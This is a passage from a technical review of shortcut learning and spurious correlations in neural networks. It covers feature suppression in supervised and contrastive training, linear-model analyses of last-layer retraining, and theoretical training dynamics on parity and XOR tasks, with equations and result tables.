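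Their analysis shows why the number of copies matters. Suppose that every entry equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise between −0.5 and 0.5, and that copies of a feature share the same noise. A maximum-margin classifier minimises the sum of squared weights while giving every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the worst case each entry contributes only half its weight, so the weights must add up to at least 2. The sum of squares is smallest when they are equal and add up to exactly 2. With 26 copies of colour and 4 of shape, each entry gets a weight of 2/30, which gives colour a total of 1.73 and shape only 0.27. The classifier therefore underuses shape, although both features are equally informative and fully present.

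Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar imbalance in a task without any shortcut. They trained a network to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs, and it learned both perfectly. But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and a plot of the two main directions of variation showed almost no trace of the hard one. The fact that a feature accounts for little variation is therefore poor evidence that it has been suppressed, and testing a decoder on new examples is a better check.

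### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

Kirichenko and colleagues introduce their results as contrary to both earlier papers, but later write that the results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues. The later statement is more accurate, because Shah and colleagues measured which features determine the network's output, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured which features a new last layer can decode. Hermann and Lampinen also measured decodability, so the comparison with their results is more direct. All the networks in the table started from random weights.

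| Core feature and easy feature | Easy feature agrees with label | Core feature agrees with label | Core feature after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape, colour | 100% | 100% | Below its untrained level in some layers |
| XOR, linear feature | 50–100% | 90% | Decodable only when the network uses it |
| Digits 7 and 9, top digit | 100% | 100% | 99% decodable |
| Cars and trucks, top digit | 100% | 100% | Close to the 61% control |
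| Cars and trucks, top digit | 95% or 99% | 100% | Close to the best attainable |
| Digit shape, colour | 95% | 100% | 92% decodable |
| Digit shape, colour | 100% | 100% | 77% decodable |

The two groups agree best where the core feature is always right and the easy one is sometimes wrong. In every such case, the core feature remained decodable. However, the change is gradual as the correlation approaches 100%. In the coloured-digit experiment, retraining already recovered less at a correlation strength of 99.5%, when the training data still held a few hundred exceptions. XOR is different because the core feature was itself unreliable. Noise in the core feature has its own effects, which are easier to analyse in linear models.

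The two results conflict when both features predict the label 100% of the time. Training made object shape less decodable than in an untrained network, but it improved the representation of the 7s and 9s. Relative difficulty may explain the difference, since 7s and 9s are made of the same kinds of strokes as zeros and ones and so may not be much harder to learn. The experiments also differ in other ways. Colour and shape belong to the same object, while the two digits occupy separate halves of the image, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks had to distinguish seven classes instead of two. Neither result supports a general rule about what networks learn when two features are perfectly redundant.

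Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature seems to be an exception to the pattern for agreement below 100%. The networks ignored the slabs even though the slabs predicted the label perfectly and the linear feature did not. But in the 10% of examples where the linear feature was unrelated to the label, its value was close to zero, so guessing would get half of them right. These examples gave only a weak signal either way, whereas the background of a waterbird on land clearly indicates the wrong class. Shah and colleagues also did not test whether the slabs were decodable.

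Pretraining matters here because a network may already represent the core feature before it is trained on data containing the shortcut. In the comparison of starting weights described earlier, random weights gave much lower feature quality than pretrained ones on Waterbirds but nearly the same on CelebA. So on CelebA, a network could learn the core feature from random weights despite the shortcut. The low score on Waterbirds could be due to the small number of pictures rather than suppression, since a network might learn birds poorly from so few even if the backgrounds were balanced.

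*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) links the amount of data to correlation strength and difficulty. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, counting the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to specify the labels once the rule is known. A complex feature shortens the description only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the rule.

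Suppose a perfect core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label, so the core feature gives a shorter description after about 3,500 examples. At 99%, the uncertainty is 0.081 bits, and it takes about 12,400 examples. At 100%, the core feature's description stays longer however large the dataset is. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to another in the order that the theory predicts. But the theory concerns the rule that produces the output, and it gives no reason for a network to represent the 7s and 9s when the top digit always predicts the label.

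### Suppression in contrastive training

Contrastive training provides some of the clearest cases of suppression. It uses no labels. The network must recognize which of many pictures is an altered copy of a given one, so any property that the two copies share can serve as a shortcut. A common loss, InfoNCE, is

L = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ))]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the representations of the two copies, each sᵢ⁻ is the similarity to a different picture, and τ, the temperature, sets how much the most similar pictures count. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a network can reach the minimum of this loss whether it represents a given feature or discards it.

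Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, placed two digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 pixels across and enlarged the other. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and fitted a linear classifier on its features to identify the small digit. The classifier's accuracy was 98.7% when both digits were the same size and 87.5% when the other was 50 pixels across, but only 24.9% at 60 pixels and 20.3% at 80. An untrained network gave about 17%. Training with labels kept the accuracy at 99% at every size, so the small digit was large enough to learn.

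The choice of contrastive method also matters. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, combined MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and decoded the ten photograph classes from a ResNet-18. Accuracy was 10% (chance) after training with SimCLR and 77% after training with MoCo-v2, another contrastive method. Both networks identified the digits almost perfectly.

Making the matching task harder can bring back a suppressed feature but weaken others. Robinson and colleagues tested this on Hermann and Lampinen's coloured objects by lowering the temperature or choosing more similar pictures for comparison. Shape and texture became easier to decode, but colour became harder. A larger representation also reduces suppression, according to *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023).

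Evidence from large models is less direct. Zhang, Lan and colleagues report that a CLIP model averaged 20% on a benchmark of similar-looking pictures that differ in details such as the direction an animal faces. They attribute this to suppression, but the benchmark tests how CLIP matches pictures with text, so a linear decoder might still recover the direction from CLIP's representation.

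## Linear models in which training mixes core and spurious features

In the XOR experiment, the core feature agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and the network often failed to learn it. Linear models cannot represent XOR, but they are simple enough that we can calculate how noise in a core feature changes what a network learns and how much a new last layer can recover.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed such a model. The input has a core part x₁ and a spurious part x₂, and the label y is a number instead of a class. In the training data,

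y = x₁β + ε_core

x₂ = yγᵀ + ε_spu

The vectors β and γ are fixed and have length 1. The noise terms ε_core and ε_spu are independent and have variances η_core² and η_spu². For example, a mislabelled picture is core noise, and a waterbird on land is spurious noise. In the test data x₂ = ε_spu, so the spurious part contains no information about the label.

The network is f(x) = xWb, where the matrix W is the feature extractor and the vector b is the last layer. Training adjusts both to minimize half the mean squared error on unlimited data. Ye and colleagues then freeze W and refit b on the test distribution.

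### Why minimizing the average loss uses both features

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are single numbers and that the whole network computes v₁x₁ + v₂x₂. Substituting the two equations above gives the error on a training example:

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ − y = (v₁ + v₂ − 1)x₁ − (1 − v₂)ε_core + v₂ε_spu

The weight v₁ appears only in the first term, so the best choice is v₁ = 1 − v₂, which removes that term. The mean squared error is then v₁²η_core² + (1 − v₁)²η_spu². It is smallest when v₁η_core² = (1 − v₁)η_spu², which gives the share of weight on the core feature:

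α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The spurious feature gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. With a core variance of 0.1 and a spurious variance of 0.3, α = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The training loss is 0.0375, compared with 0.05 for the core feature alone. The loss is lower because each feature is a separate noisy measurement of the label, and this weighted average is more accurate than the better measurement alone. As in the earlier log-odds example, the more reliable feature gets more weight.

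### Why retraining amplifies noise

Now suppose the representation has only one entry, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂. In the test data, the spurious feature x₂ is pure noise. A new last layer can only rescale the entry. Multiplying it by 4/3 restores the core feature x₁ to its proper weight of 1 but also raises the weight on the noise to 1/3. The test error is then (0.1 + 0.3/9)/2 = 0.067, while the best possible error, from the core feature alone, is 0.05.

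Ye and colleagues proved that this holds more generally. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining is at most

(1 + η_core²/η_spu²) × η_core²/2

plus a term that shrinks to zero as the first training continues. In the example this limit is also 0.067.

The result is much worse with the variances swapped, which makes α = 0.25 and the best possible error 0.15. Multiplying by 4 restores the core signal but gives the spurious noise a weight of 3, so the error is 0.6. A smaller multiplier does better, although it leaves the core signal too weak. If x₁ has variance 1, the best multiplier is about 2.1 and the error is 0.39, or 2.6 times the best possible. Ye and colleagues proved that when the core noise is larger than the spurious noise, the error is at least 1 + q·η_core²/(2η_spu²) times the best possible. The factor q depends on the learned weights and on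 how much the core feature varies. It is at most 1, so the bound can reach 2.5 here.

A wider representation could avoid the problem if another entry contained the background alone, because the last layer could then subtract it. The lower bound excludes this case through its assumption that only one combination of entries produces the core signal, which requires the representation to have no more entries than the core part of the input. The bound therefore applies to networks that compress their input heavily.

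### Noisy labels in Dominoes, Waterbirds and CelebA

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction on the Dominoes pictures that pair vehicles (the core feature) with digits. They mislabeled between 0% and 20% of the vehicles and, separately, between 0% and 20% of the digits. Then they paired vehicles and digits that had the same label, right or wrong. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, both before and after training the network on these pictures, and compared the results on correctly labeled test pictures.

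Training on the pictures improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the vehicles had less noise than the digits, and reduced it by 12 points at the other extreme. With the vehicle noise held constant, cleaner digits made the result worse, so the harm that wrong labels can do even without a shortcut does not explain the whole pattern.

On Waterbirds, labels were flipped to create up to 10% core noise while spurious noise stayed at 5%. With no core noise, training did 1.8 points better than the pretrained features, but it was already doing worse than them at 6% core noise and was 5.5 points worse at 10%. On CelebA, the benefit of training fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 as core noise increased.

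Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps some features that the labels have not influenced:

1. Run the training pictures through a pretrained extractor, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which their representations vary most.
2. Freeze these directions as part of the new representation (a quarter of its entries in the main experiments).
3. Train a second copy of the extractor in the standard way to supply the other entries, together with a last layer that uses both parts.
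4. Retrain the last layer on data from the test distribution.

The method works in the linear model because the frozen and trained entries mix the features in different proportions. Suppose a trained entry is 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ and a frozen one is x₁ + x₂. Then 1.5 times the frozen entry minus 2 times the trained one equals x₁. Ye and colleagues proved that with enough frozen entries, the error approaches the lowest possible for almost any combination of noise levels.

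The next table shows worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. The groups are defined by the spurious feature alone because the labels were unreliable, so these figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

| Benchmark and core noise | Standard training | Frozen PCA features only | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Waterbirds, 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 92.4% |
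| Waterbirds, mean of six noise levels | 91.4% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| CelebA, 0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 95.3% |
| CelebA, 10% | 92.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% |
| CelebA, mean of six noise levels | 94.2% | 92.2% | 94.5% |

With 10% core noise on Waterbirds, Freeze then Train beat the best rival method, invariant risk minimization, by 4.5 points. But the pretrained features alone did slightly better, so this gain comes from preserving features already learned from ImageNet. The CelebA results are better evidence for combining the two kinds of feature, although the improvement over standard training is small. On Dominoes, Freeze then Train averaged 78.1% over 25 combinations of noise, 4.1 points above standard training.

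In this model, the spurious part of a training example is always the label plus noise, so there is no distinct group of exceptions like the waterbirds on land. To add such a group, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, reverse the sign of the spurious part in a small share of examples. Their repair method, which needs no group labels, zeroes the entries of the representation that are typically higher in a class's misclassified examples than in its correctly classified ones, then refits the last layer.

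### Shortcuts when the core feature predicts perfectly

Ye and colleagues put the core noise in the original Waterbirds data at 0% and the spurious noise at 5%. With no core noise, α = 1. The model therefore correctly predicts that last-layer retraining works well on Waterbirds, but it wrongly predicts that the original network does not use the background.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why a linear classifier would use a spurious feature that it does not need. In the simplest case, the core entry c always equals the label (+1 or −1), and the spurious entry s usually does. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This requires w_c + w_s ≥ 1 for the majority and w_c − w_s ≥ 1 for the exceptions. The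 solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, because any weight on s raises one group's scores by as much as it lowers the other's. Ordinary training of a logistic regression by gradient descent approaches this classifier when some linear classifier can fit all the examples.

The solution changes if the core feature is faint in some examples. Suppose that c is only 0.2 times the label in the hardest majority example but equals the label in the few exceptions. A model that uses c alone now needs a weight of 5, whose square is 25. A model that uses both features must satisfy 0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 0.67, whose squares sum to only 3.2. This model misclassifies a new exception with a faint core feature, giving it a score of 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33. Balanced data with faint examples in both groups would add the requirement 0.2w_c − w_s ≥ 1, and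 the solution would again use only c, with w_c = 5 and w_s = 0.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference between groups a *geometric skew*. They found that separating more examples of handwritten digits or photographs takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample includes more hard cases. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious entry is ±1, its weight satisfies

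1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

At r = 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then changes a score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a score of 1 negative. As r approaches 1, the upper bound approaches zero.

There is also a *statistical skew*, which depends on how often each kind of example occurs. At the start of training, all examples have similar losses, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the input entry that the weight multiplies. In the simplest case with a correlation strength of 95%, this average is 1 for the core entry and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the spurious one. Later steps correct the imbalance slowly because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The ratio of the spurious contribution to the core one declines in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring t.

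To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every picture, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin classifier, yet neural networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, for both digits and photographs.

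### Memorizing the exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found a worse failure when they added noise to the input. Each of their 1,000 training examples had 300 entries. One was a core feature equal to the label, another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random. Logistic regression classified every training example correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, although the core feature alone would have given 100%.

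The shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same score. A classifier that relies on the shortcut misclassifies the exceptions unless it memorizes them from their random entries. To memorize one, it can add that example's random entries to the weights, multiplied by the example's label and a small constant κ. This improves the example's score by about 298κ, while any other example's score typically changes by only about 17κ (√298 ≈ 17), up or down. If there are few enough exceptions compared with the number of random entries, using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions takes smaller weights than using the core feature.

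Memorization does not help with new exceptions, on which accuracy was only about 30%. The first Waterbirds network showed the same pattern. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier can depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when there are more examples than weights, so this dependence does not require the excess of weights that earlier explanations often blamed.

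The core feature is one of the classifier's inputs, so this is purely a failure to use it. The analysis also suggests why discarding examples worked better than resampling in the earlier comparison of balancing methods. Removing majority examples can change the maximum-margin classifier, whereas giving exceptions more weight does not.

Another solution is to aim for equal scores instead of merely large enough ones. In Puli and colleagues' example, a linear classifier can give every training point the same score on the correct side only if it uses the core feature alone. They tested several losses that discourage large scores. One of these adds a penalty proportional to f(x)², and it raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments. These experiments trained whole networks, so the gains could come from better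 features as well as better weights.

A large learning rate and strong weight decay may work similarly, by keeping scores from growing. Changing these two settings altered the worst-group accuracy of standard training on CelebA by over 20 points. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* also links large learning rates to robustness in tasks where the core feature is perfectly informative.

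The loss function matters a lot in these linear examples. Least squares would solve Puli and colleagues' task exactly, because it penalizes scores above the target as well as below it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied labels that depend only on the core feature and some noise, with a spurious feature that is correlated with the core one. They proved that when least squares has no penalty on the weights, its reliance on the spurious feature is zero on average. Ye and colleagues reach a different result because their spurious feature depends on the label, including its noise, and so adds information that the core feature lacks.

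A penalty on squared weights makes the model rely on the spurious feature again. Suppose that both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the core feature's weight from 1 to 0.725 and raises the spurious feature's weight from 0 to 0.225, because dividing the weight between two similar features makes the sum of squares smaller. Bombari and Mondelli also showed that a wide network with fixed random features behaves like penalized regression even without an explicit penalty. Their result does not directly apply to trained classifiers, since weight decay reduced the reliance on gender in the CelebA experiments.

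### Assuming good features and looking for a robust last layer

Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded from their experiment that standard training may already learn sufficient features. In their theory, they therefore assume such features and study which last layer will work in a new domain.

In their model, every picture has a hidden vector ε = ε₀ + bₑ, where bₑ is the average for domain e. The label depends on ε through the same vector β* in every domain. The frozen representation is x = Aₑε, so each domain transforms the hidden vector in its own way. Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE) tries to undo these transformations and fit one classifier to all the domains:

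minimize Σₑ E[ℓ(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)x, y)]

subject to softmax(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)μₑ) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every domain e

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, k is the number of classes, and μₑ and Σₑ are the mean and covariance of the representation in domain e. Multiplying by Σₑ^(−1/2) whitens each domain separately. The constraint makes the model assign equal probability to every class at each domain's mean representation, so differences between domain means cannot affect the prediction. For a new domain, DARE averages the training domains' adjustments.

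In the regression version, the solution is β* without its components in the directions where the domain averages differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this solution is *minimax*, meaning no other linear predictor has a smaller worst-case error over the new domains they allow. Those domains can vary freely in directions where the training domains differ, but only to a limited extent in other directions.

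The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. If the adjustment does not mix the two kinds of direction, the worst-case squared error is (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖², where ρ limits the length of the new domain's hidden average, and a predictor that always outputs zero has the same worst case. More encouragingly, if the domain averages vary in only m directions and everything outside them is stable, m suitably different training domains are enough to find the minimax predictor exactly.

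With the same frozen features, DARE beat a standard last layer by about 3 points on each of the four domains of Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in different visual styles. It mostly gained less elsewhere, and on one domain of another dataset it was 3.6 points worse. Labelled pictures from the test domain had helped far more. Even with good features, generalizing to a new domain is evidently difficult without information about which features will remain reliable.

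### Nonlinear features and limited data

In all these models, the core feature is a weighted sum of the inputs or of frozen features. It can be noisy, faint or mixed with the spurious feature, but not complex. The models therefore cannot explain why the XOR network relied more on the easy feature even when the complex one was more reliable. In that case, Ye and colleagues' formula would predict more reliance on the complex feature.

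The main theorems of Ye and colleagues and of Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited training data, so a model cannot fit the data by memorizing a few exceptions. The analyses by Nagarajan and colleagues and by Puli and colleagues do cover limited data, but they give the classifier the core feature ready-made, so they cannot show whether a network would learn it.

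## Training dynamics in nonlinear networks

Finding out whether a network would build the core feature itself while a shortcut is available requires following both features through training. Four papers do this for small networks, and their results seem to conflict. Standard training learns the core feature in two of them but not in the other two.

### Parity functions and the first gradient

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) used inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. A *parity function* multiplies a chosen set of entries, so it equals −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Its degree is the number of entries in the set, and a parity of degree 2 is the XOR feature from the earlier experiments. The core feature is a parity of c entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a parity of s other entries, with s smaller than c, and the remaining entries are noise.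 The correlation strength λ is the share of examples in which the two parities agree.

Parities of higher degree are harder to learn, because training time grows exponentially with the degree. Qiu and colleagues also used an easier task, *staircase functions*, which take the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …. A network can learn these one term at a time.

The simpler parity has an advantage from the first training step. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer of these neurons that outputs zero before training, all examples start with the same loss. The gradient for a neuron's weight on entry xⱼ is then proportional to the average of y·xⱼ, counting only the examples that switch the neuron on. If xⱼ belongs to the core parity, y·xⱼ is the product of the other c − 1 core entries, since xⱼ² = 1. The gradient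 therefore depends on how strongly that product correlates with the neuron being on.

For a neuron with equal weights, "on" means that most entries are +1. This majority vote correlates more strongly with products of a few entries than with products of many. Let ξₖ be its correlation with the product of k entries. Compared with the gradient on a noise entry, the extra gradient is, up to sign,

(λ − ½)(ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁) for a spurious entry

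½(ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1)) for a core entry

The ratio of the spurious gradient to the core gradient grows like n^((c−s)/2), where n is the number of entries in the input. For a spurious parity of degree 4 and a core parity of degree 10 in an input of 21 entries, with λ = 0.9, the spurious gradient is about 16 times as large. If the degrees were equal, the spurious gradient would be only 2λ − 1 times the core gradient, so the spurious feature has a head start because it is simpler.

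### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

Suppose the network has learned the spurious parity but not yet the core one. Its best output is then log(λ/(1−λ)) times the spurious parity, the same log-odds as in the earlier two-feature example (2.20 at λ = 0.9). With this output, the network gives the correct label a probability of λ when the spurious parity matches the label and 1 − λ when it doesn't.

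The logistic loss weights each example's contribution to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The majority makes up a share λ of the data, and each of its examples has weight 1 − λ. The exceptions make up a share 1 − λ, and each has weight λ. Each group therefore contributes λ(1−λ). These contributions cancel for the spurious feature, which stops growing, but add up to 2λ(1−λ) for the core feature.

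Without a shortcut, every example would start at p = ½ and the total would be ½. Dividing the two totals shows that the shortcut multiplies the core gradient by

4λ(1−λ)

This is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and about 0.04 at 0.99. It reaches zero only if the shortcut never fails. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network still outputs roughly zero, so it describes the start of core learning.

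Qiu and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden neurons on fresh examples at every step. The time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. But the network eventually learned the core function perfectly, even at λ = 0.99.

With a fixed training set, the delay can become a permanent loss. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups for two hard tasks. In one, the core staircase has degree 14, the spurious one has degree 10, and λ is 0.9. In the other, each picture joins a cat or dog (the core feature) to a car or truck, and λ is 0.95.

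| Task | Trained on balanced data | Trained on skewed data | Skewed training, then a balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircases | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Cats and dogs | 85% | 69% | 78% |

Fitting a new last layer closed less than a third of the gap on the staircase tasks and about half of it on the image tasks. Much of the loss in these tasks therefore came from the network failing to learn features.

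The network also learned the two staircases at the same time, whereas it learned the spurious parity well before the core one. This timing matters for repair methods such as Just Train Twice, which trains a first network briefly and treats the examples it misclassifies as the exceptions. These errors matched the true exceptions well for parities and Waterbirds. In the two hard tasks, fewer than half of the examples in either set were ever in both.

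### Core and spurious subnetworks

Qiu and colleagues found that most neurons in the trained networks specialized. Some developed large weights on the spurious entries early in training and kept them. Others gradually developed large weights on the core entries, without the early rise on the spurious ones. Neurons in a four-layer network divided in the same way, and core neurons in one layer drew mainly on core neurons in the layer below.

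In image networks, one cannot tell a neuron's role from its input weights. Qiu and colleagues therefore fitted two last layers on balanced data, one to predict the core feature and one to predict the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, 135 entries of the representation had substantial weight for predicting the bird, 72 for predicting the background, and only 6 for both. Removing those 6 lowered accuracy on the bird from 92% to 89%.

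The small overlap is weaker evidence of separate subnetworks than it looks, because random selections of 135 and 72 entries from the 2,048 in a ResNet-50 would share about 5. In the skin-lesion study, Le and colleagues also found single entries that responded to both the lesion and the coloured patch.

A simplified loss helps to explain why the spurious subnetwork survives after the network has learned the core feature. Let the core part of the network contribute γ_c in the direction of the correct label, and let the spurious part contribute γ_s in the direction that the shortcut indicates. The average loss is

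L = −λ ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1−λ) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When γ_c is zero, the best γ_s is the full log-odds. When γ_c is large, the majority's loss is close to λe^(−γ_c−γ_s) and that of the exceptions to (1−λ)e^(−γ_c+γ_s). The sum is smallest when e^(2γ_s) = λ/(1−λ), which is half the log-odds. (In their text, Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero, but this does not follow from their formula.) At λ = 0.9, γ_s thus falls from 2.20 only to 1.10, so a network can classify every example correctly and still use the shortcut.

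At λ = 0.6 the limit is only 0.20, and in the experiments the spurious parity did become less decodable as the network learned the core parity. At high λ the spurious parity stayed decodable, even with a penalty on the weights.

On balanced data the best γ_s is zero, so a new last layer should put little weight on the spurious neurons. The average last-layer weights in the parity experiment confirm this.

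| Last layer | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Retrained on skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |

For staircases, balanced retraining raised the ratio from 1.79 to 17. In both tasks, retraining worked mainly by removing the spurious neurons' influence on the output, while the hidden neurons did not change.

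### An XOR feature with a linear shortcut

The theory so far treats each stage of training separately and assumes the outcome of the previous one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a simpler case from the random starting weights onward. Each input has d entries of +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, an XOR feature, and the shortcut is the single entry x₃. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and ordinary gradient descent trains both layers on fresh batches of examples.

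The two papers define λ in opposite ways. Qiu and colleagues use it for the share of examples in which the shortcut works, while LaBonte and Muthukumar use it for the share in which the shortcut fails. The same strong correlation is therefore λ = 0.9 in the first paper and λ = 0.1 in the second. From here on, m is the share of examples in which the shortcut fails, so m = 1 − λ in the formulas above.

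Training goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** A neuron supports the shortcut only if its weight on x₃ has the same sign as its output weight. Where the signs differ, the gradient pushes the weight on x₃ through zero. This takes very few steps.
2. **Rapid growth.** The weight on x₃ now grows exponentially. The XOR weights can grow exponentially too, but the term that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals x₃ for almost every input.
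3. **Suppression.** The network is increasingly confident on the majority, so those examples contribute less and less to the gradient. The shortcut grows more slowly, and growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

The main theorem covers a training run about as long as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As d increases, accuracy at the end of this run tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority. The theorem requires m to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share of the data must shrink as the inputs get longer.

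This condition comes from the third phase, in which each step changes the weight w on x₃ by approximately

ηw(1 − m − φ(γ))

where η is the learning rate and γ is the typical size of the network's score. By the end of the run γ has grown to about log log d, which makes 1 − φ(γ) about 1/log d. If m were larger than this, the expression would turn negative and the shortcut would stop growing. The condition does not imply a lack of exceptions. The batches grow faster than d, so if m shrinks slowly enough, each batch contains more and more of them.

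The theorem bounds the accuracy of the network's own predictions. LaBonte and Muthukumar state no result for a retrained last layer, but their proof implies a limit on its accuracy. In the third phase, x₃ alone determines which neurons are on for nearly every input, so nearly all inputs with x₃ = +1 turn on the same neurons. On those inputs, any weighted sum of the neurons' outputs is a linear function of the input. A linear function can get at most three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ right, so a new last layer could reach an accuracy of only about 75% on balanced data. A wide enough untrained network has no such limit, because its neurons switch on for many different combinations of entries.

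At the end of this run, the network has failed at feature learning and also has poor weights. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment, in which decoders could reliably recover XOR only from networks that used it.

The outlook is better when m stays constant as d grows. The shortcut then stops growing once φ(γ) = 1 − m, which means that γ equals the log-odds γ* = ln((1−m)/m). The exceptions still have a high loss at this point and continue to strengthen the XOR weights. For one idealized neuron that has reached this balance, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated that the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

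R = 2m(1−m)γ*

and overtakes the shortcut after a time of ln(√γ*/w₀)/R, where w₀ is its starting size. The factor 2m(1−m) is the same total that gave the slowdown of 4λ(1−λ). If w₀ is 0.001, the crossing takes about 18 units of time at m = 0.1 and 84 at m = 0.01, where one unit is 1/η training steps.

Simulations with 100 entries and 10 neurons gave similar results. When the minority was large enough, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Different neurons represented the two features, and the shortcut remained. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary because they have no proof for a whole network at constant m.

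### Learning both features from the first step

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses data in which the core feature disagrees with the label with probability α and the spurious feature does so with probability β, which varies between training domains. It proves that standard training strengthens both features, and that the spurious feature gains more at every step if β, averaged across the domains, is lower than α.

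The first step shows why. Each feature's weight changes in proportion to the average of the label times the feature, which is 1 − 2α for the core feature and 1 − 2β for the spurious one. If shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%, the averages are 0.5 and 0.7. Both features start to grow at once because the main theorem uses a linear activation: the neurons simply pass on their weighted sums. (The paper treats nonlinear activations separately.)

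Chen and colleagues use the theorem to explain why last-layer retraining works. But in this linear network, every neuron assigned to a class receives the same update, so training adds the same mixture of core and spurious features to each. A new last layer could separate the two only by using differences left over from the random starting weights. The theorem shows that the network responds to the core feature, but that response alone doesn't make the feature easy to isolate. The core feature was also hard to isolate in Ye and colleagues' linear model when the representation held too few different mixtures.

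Chen and colleagues also analysed invariant risk minimization, which adds a penalty to favour features with a stable relation to the label. The penalty's effect depends on what the network has already learned. If the penalty is heavy from the start of training, the network learns neither feature. After enough standard training, the penalty strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. If the network has barely learned the core feature during standard training, however, the penalty weakens it further.

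Their remedy, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), aims to learn more features before the robust objective begins:

1. Train the network in the standard way. Put the training examples it classifies correctly in a *retention set* and the others in an *augmentation set*.
2. Keep the feature extractor, attach a new last layer with random weights, and train both to minimize the highest average loss on any augmentation set. The full training set also counts as one of these.
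3. During the same training, add a penalty for losses on the retention sets, calculated with the last layers from earlier rounds. This discourages the extractor from losing features that those layers need.
4. Divide the examples again and repeat. Stop when a new round no longer fits the training data well, and average the last layers of the successful rounds.

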